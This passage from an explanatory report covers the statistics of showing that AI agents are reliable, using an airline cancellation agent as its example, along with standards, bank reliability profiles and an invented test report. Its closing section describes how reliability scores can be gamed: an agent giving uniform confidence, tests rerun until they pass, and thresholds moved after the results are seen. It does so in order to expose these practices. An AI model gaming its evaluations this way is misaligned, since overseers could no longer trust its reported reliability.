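Even with full access, relating scores to failures would take a lot of data. If one agent wrongly cancels a ticket in 1 of every 10,000 requests and another does so in 2, a researcher would need to check about 235,000 requests for each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The two agents would also have to work under similar conditions. As Rabanser and colleagues note, a person who reviews an agent's work before it takes effect can catch its errors. If an agent is wrong in 10% of cases and staff catch 95% of its mistakes, only 0.5% of customers get the wrong result. Without that review, the same agent would have the same test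 score but give 10% of customers the wrong result, 20 times as many.

Few studies appear to relate scores before release to later incident rates. A company that updates its agent often could run one, but it would need to record the test scores of every update, including the uneventful ones, and then the rate of confirmed errors in a random sample of real conversations. With 20 updates, only a correlation stronger than about 0.44 would be statistically significant, so a weak but useful link between scores and errors could take years to establish.

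## Reporting the metrics as evidence of robustness

A test can support the claim that a system fails no more often than a stated rate on particular requests under particular conditions, but it cannot show that the system is robust in general. Few studies link test scores to later failures, so the claim should cover only the tested tasks, or a population from which the tester drew them at random.

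Suppose the airline wants to claim that its agent wrongly cancels tickets in fewer than 1% of the requests it should refuse.

### What 300 successes show

A tester draws 300 such requests at random from the airline's records and runs each once. The agent refuses every time. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^300. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

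(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099

The airline can claim a failure rate below about 1%, because an agent that fails more often would pass the test less than 5% of the time.

One failure raises the limit to 1.6%. To allow for one failure and still claim a limit of 1%, a tester needs to plan about 470 runs from the start.

### Thirty tasks run ten times

Three hundred successes from 30 requests run ten times each support a much weaker claim than 300 successes from separate requests. Suppose the agent always fails on 5% of requests and never on the rest. Then 30 random requests have a 21% chance (0.95^30) of including none that fail, and repeating them doesn't change that. For 300 separate random requests, the chance is about 1 in 5 million.

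The 300 successes from 30 requests give a different 95% limit for each question:

- The average failure rate on those 30 requests is below 1%.
- The average failure rate on all requests like them is below 9.5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/30).
- The failure rate on any one of them, chosen in advance, is below 26%, because it has only ten runs.

The 9.5% is based on the worst case, in which each request either always passes or always fails. The intraclass correlation would normally show how much the repeats add, but a tester can't estimate it when every run passes, because the results don't vary. Ten paraphrases of each request cover more wordings but have the same problem.

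### Failure rates that testing cannot reach

Halving the claimed failure rate doubles the number of failure-free runs needed to support it. A claim of at most 1 failure in a million runs requires about 3 million independent runs without a failure. Engineers faced this problem long before language models, because aviation authorities wanted fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

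*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long it would take to observe one failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system has a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours, so waiting for one failure would take over a million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

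Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which combine test results with prior belief. After t₀ hours without a failure, an observer who started with no information should estimate the chance of surviving another t hours as

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 is one half, and the chance of another million is about 0.1%. An observer who starts with a strong belief in the system can conclude more, but most of the confidence then comes from that belief. For example, an engineer who tests for 1,000 hours and wants even odds of a million more without failure must essentially have believed in those odds before testing.

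Repairing each fault as it appears doesn't solve the problem. In test data from a command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini found that reaching an estimated mean time to failure of 289 units took 22 times that long in testing. Reaching 1,054 units took 70 times that mean time to failure. Frequent faults show up early, so later faults take longer to find and repairing them improves the system less. A repair can also add a new fault. The problem is even harder for an airline that replaces its agent's model, because the replacement may change any of the agent's behaviour.

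Agents are easier to test in parallel than aircraft computers. Butler and Finelli assumed that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies of a system, but an airline can run thousands of simulated conversations at once. If each run cost 10 cents, 3 million runs would cost $300,000, which is expensive but possible. Finding 3 million different, realistic requests would be harder.

Other doubts matter more when testing is easier, as Littlewood and Strigini (2011) noted in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their 1993 paper. One is whether the rule for what counts as a failure can be trusted. If the airline's grader misses half of all wrongful cancellations at random, the upper limit doubles. If it can't recognise a certain kind of failure, the test sets no limit on that kind. Littlewood and Strigini also say that how low a failure rate can be shown depends on the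 system and the evidence. They reject a common reading of the 1993 paper, that software can never be shown to fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, and they want every claim to state how confident the tester is in it.

### Evidence besides testing

One alternative is to use the developer's record as evidence. If a method has succeeded in all n earlier projects, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of success in the next one at (n + 1)/(n + 2), again for an observer with no prior information. After five successful releases, that is 86%. This estimate still assumes that the next project resembles the earlier ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing measure of similarity between software products.

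A company can also have one model check another's decisions. Multiplying their failure rates can understate how often both fail, because the same requests may be hard for both. If the agent is wrong in 1% of cases and the checker misses 1% of the errors, multiplying gives 1 failure in 10,000. But suppose a tenth of requests are hard, and each model independently fails on 10% of those and on none of the others. Each still fails on 1% of requests overall, but both fail on 1 in 1,000, ten times the calculated rate. Programs written by separate teams have this problem too. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together much more often than independent programs would have.

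Mathematical proof can give stronger assurance, but only about a formal description of the system, which may not match the real world. Littlewood and Strigini therefore favour designs that rely less on complex software, such as those that put safety-critical functions in small, separate parts that are easier to check. British nuclear guidance at the time was similar. Assessors were never to assume a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software, which in practice meant adding separate protection.

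The airline could do the same by moving the basic cancellation rules into the tool. A short program can check the booking time, the fare and whether the customer has insurance, and engineers can test every combination. The agent would still have to judge whether an illness qualifies, but it could no longer cancel an uninsured economy ticket, however persuasively the customer phrased the request.

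Butler and Finelli saw only two options for life-critical software, accepting a less demanding target or giving up on measuring reliability by experiment, and found neither appealing. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, recommends probabilistic testing, with the caveat that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

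### What rules and guidance ask for

The EU's AI Act is binding law, but its robustness requirement applies only to systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 15 requires these systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Providers must also state accuracy levels, and the metrics used to measure them, in the instructions for use.

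The article names no metric, minimum score or number of runs, and leaves it to the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, including credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

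The ISO/IEC 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks is voluntary. Part 1 (2021) surveys assessment methods. Part 2 (2023) explains how to choose and apply formal methods, which can prove, for example, that a network's output stays the same across a defined range of inputs. Neither part sets a pass mark for a language model agent. Formal proofs are also hard to apply to free text because nobody can easily define the full range of equivalent wordings.

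The US draft guide NIST AI 800-2 covers automated benchmark tests of language models, and its practices are voluntary too. It focuses on capability but notes that many of the practices also suit robustness. It treats the number of runs per task as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, and suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for individual items as well as totals.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) recommends making repeated runs a basic requirement, along with perturbation tests, measures of the agent's confidence and reports of the worst outcomes. It also recommends that evaluators state whether a person will review the agent's work, because 90% accuracy may be enough for an assistant but too low for an agent that acts alone. The Princeton researchers use five runs per task themselves but don't derive that number from a required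 precision, and they recommend reliability thresholds without specifying any.

One of the comment's recommendations goes beyond the evidence. Princeton University wants NIST to warn that faulty benchmarks can distort reliability metrics more than accuracy. On Princeton's own leaderboard, removing the faulty airline tasks changed accuracy more than it changed any reliability score. Of the reliability scores, predictability changed most.

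### A reliability profile for each agent

US banks have less guidance on agents than on older models. In April 2026, federal banking agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from their guidance on model risk. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft by Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), proposes a standard document to help fill this gap. Its lead author is a former acting head of the US agency that supervises national banks, and its sponsor, MLCommons, is a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks.

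Each profile describes one deployed agent and makes a claim that tests could prove false. The claim states how independently the agent works, in what setting, which actions it may and may not take, and what controls contain it. In one example, a bank's agent investigates alerts about possible money laundering. It may read customer data and recommend a decision, but it may not close a case or file a report with the authorities. An analyst must approve every decision. This agent's profile expires after a month, or sooner if the bank changes the model, tools or controls.

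The evidence for a profile falls into three levels. At Level 1, the bank compiles the claim from its documents and settings without running the agent. At Level 2, the bank tests the agent, and at Level 3, an independent assessor tests it. A bank may have better evidence for some parts of the claim than for others, so the profile's headline level is the lowest level that any part has.

The draft keeps the test metrics separate, including success across runs, consistency across equivalent inputs, robustness to perturbations and compliance with rules. The bank sets minimum results, called floors, before testing. A failed safety floor blocks the profile however good the averages are. But the draft gives almost no numbers. Its examples refer to a "mandatory threshold" without giving its value, and it lists the right number of runs as an open question.

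That omission could undermine the floors, one of which requires the agent to make no attempt at a prohibited filing. An agent that attempts one in 1% of runs would pass a test of 30 independent runs 74% of the time, but a test of 300 only 5% of the time. A bank that wants the profile is therefore more likely to get it with fewer runs. Replacing "no attempts" with "an upper limit below 1%" would remove that incentive.

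The proposal is stronger on human review. A bank may say that an analyst approves every decision when in practice the analyst clicks "approve" without reading. Hsu and colleagues suggest occasionally inserting wrong but harmless proposals, blocking them before they take effect, and counting how many the reviewers catch. They also suggest checking how long approvals take and how often reviewers reject or edit a proposal. An airline that relies on staff to catch its agent's mistakes could measure its own review the same way.

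### One score or several

Rabanser and colleagues use a single averaged score, which makes it easier to compare many models and follow them over time. Its fixed formula also stops a developer from advertising whichever of the twelve metrics looks best. They acknowledge that the choice of metrics and weights is subjective and advise users to look at the individual metrics as well.

An average lets a good result hide a bad one:

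| | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent D | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| Agent E | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.83 |

An airline that sends uncertain cases to staff needs E, because E's confidence better predicts whether it is right, but an airline that has to answer every customer automatically may prefer D. The concern that led Rabanser and colleagues to keep safety out of the average applies to any weakness that a particular user can't tolerate.

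Separate floors can also reject an acceptable agent. If such an agent has a 95% chance of passing each of eight floors, and the results are independent, it will pass all eight only 66% of the time. The team will then be tempted to rerun the tests or relax a floor. A few floors measured on enough tasks are better than many measured on too few. Floors are the better choice for a release decision because they prevent a weak result from being averaged away. A composite score is more useful for following a long series of versions, as long as its components appear beside it.

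### The success level behind a headline

A headline number can also depend on the success rate it requires. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task the model can complete at a chosen success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) used the same set of results to put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, at about an hour for 50% success but only about 15 minutes for 80%.

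METR estimates these horizons by fitting a curve to success and task length. With these two rounded figures, the curve is

odds of success = 60 / (task length in minutes)

At 60 minutes the odds of success are 1 to 1, or 50%, and at 15 minutes they are 4 to 1, or 80%. For 99% success, the odds must be 99 to 1, which gives a horizon of about 36 seconds. The 36-second figure is an extrapolation and shouldn't be taken literally, since a few broken tasks or an error in the curve's shape would change it greatly. But it shows why a company that needs 99% success can't plan around a 50% horizon.

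Even an 80% horizon doesn't mean that the model has an 80% chance of solving each 15-minute task. It could be like agent A, which always solves the same eight out of ten tasks, or like agent B, which solves each task in 80% of runs.

### A model report

A complete report for version 2.4 of the airline's agent might look like this. All the details are invented. The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals.

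| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| System | Version 2.4, with a record of the exact model, instructions, tools, control loop and temperature. The airline alternated its runs with those of version 2.3 over the same week. |
| Limits set before testing | Accuracy of at least 88%; a loss of at most 1 point against version 2.3; wrongful cancellations below 1%; a loss of at most 3 points from rewording. The whole 95% interval must meet each limit. |
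| Tasks | 400 requests from a random sample of August's English-language cancellation requests. |
| Runs | Five per task for each version, or 2,000 per version. |
| Accuracy | 92.0% (89.8% to 94.2%). All the failures were wrong refund amounts or refusals of valid requests. |
| Consistency | Two runs of a task disagree 5.5% of the time. All five runs passed on 85.0% of tasks (81.5% to 88.5%). |
| Change from version 2.3 | A gain of 1.5 points (from a loss of 0.5 to a gain of 3.5). |
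| Flips between versions | 15 negative and 21 positive, averaged over all pairs of runs. Two runs of the same version differ on 26 tasks for version 2.3 and 22 for version 2.4. |
| Broken tasks | Three tasks went from five passes to five failures, and ten more runs of each version confirmed the change. All three involve tickets that customers bought with vouchers. |
| Wrongful cancellations | None in a separate random sample of 300 requests that the agent should refuse, with one run each. The 95% upper limit is 1%. |
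| Rewording | One paraphrase of each of 200 tasks, with five runs. Two people who hadn't seen the originals confirmed the correct results. Accuracy fell from 91.5% to 89.0%, a loss of 2.5 points (from a gain of 0.5 to a loss of 5.5). |
| Failed tool | With the booking lookup switched off, the agent correctly handed 97 of 100 requests to staff (91% to 99%). |
| Grader check | Employees marked 100 passes and 60 failures again. They found one wrong pass and three wrong failures. Correcting for these rates would lower accuracy to about 91.5%. |
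| Exclusions | The airline dropped 20 of the 420 requests it drew, before running the agent, because two employees disagreed about the correct result. Counting them all as failures would give an accuracy of 87.6%. |
| Earlier attempts | None on these tasks. The engineers developed version 2.4 on a different set. |
| Claims not supported | A failure rate well below 1%; resistance to people who search for a wording that works; performance in other languages, on other kinds of request or under a new fare policy. |
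| Expiry | After three months, or when the airline changes the model, instructions, tools or policy. |

The version meets three of the four limits. Its measured loss from rewording is 2.5 points, which is under the limit of 3, but the interval extends to 5.5, so the airline can't claim that the loss is small enough. Testing more paraphrases probably won't help. If the measured loss stayed at 2.5 points, shrinking the margin of error from 3 points to the required 0.5 would take 36 times as many tasks, or 7,200. The engineers would do better to improve how the agent handles informal wording.

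Two runs of the same version differ on 24 tasks on average, so the 36 flips are only 12 more than that average. The voucher failures are real, however, and a good overall result doesn't justify leaving them unfixed. The airline could send voucher requests to staff until it finds the cause.

The exclusions also matter because the agent's accuracy would fall just below the limit of 88% if it handled every disputed request wrongly. That is unlikely, but readers can judge this only because the report gives the number of exclusions and the reason for them.

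### Gaming and late thresholds

Rabanser and colleagues warn that developers can raise reliability scores without fixing the failures behind them. Some of their metrics are easy to raise this way. An agent with 80% accuracy can get a perfect calibration score by reporting 80% confidence on every task, even though that confidence doesn't indicate which tasks it will fail. Measuring whether confidence separates successes from failures exposes this problem. A robustness ratio rises if the baseline gets worse. If accuracy is 80% with the original wording and 76% with paraphrases, the ratio is 0.95. An update that lowers only the original score to 76% raises the ratio to 1. Publishing accuracy in both conditions exposes the drop.

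Repeating a test until the system passes is harder for readers to detect. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing 300 independent runs without a failure. If its developer repeats the test five times with new requests and reports only the best result, the chance rises to 22%. Extending a test after a bad result has a similar effect. If a tester plans 300 runs but extends the test to 473 whenever there is one failure, the number needed for a test designed to allow one failure, the same agent has a 7.5% chance of passing instead of 5%. The report therefore has to state the planned number of runs and every earlier attempt.

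A threshold chosen after seeing the results does not constrain the decision. If the airline's managers raise their limit from 3 points to 6 after seeing the 5.5, the interval for the loss from rewording stays the same, but the new limit allows a result that the old one ruled out. They may have a good reason for the change, such as a plan for staff to review every cancellation. The report should then give both limits, the date of the change and the reason.

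Hsu and colleagues expect banks and vendors to describe their agents favourably. Their countermeasures include disregarding any claim made without evidence. For comparisons between institutions, they propose that independent assessors use hidden tasks and replace them regularly. They leave pilot projects to determine whether this is enough. An outside assessor can also keep the dated plan and the record of failed attempts, which a developer has little reason to publish.
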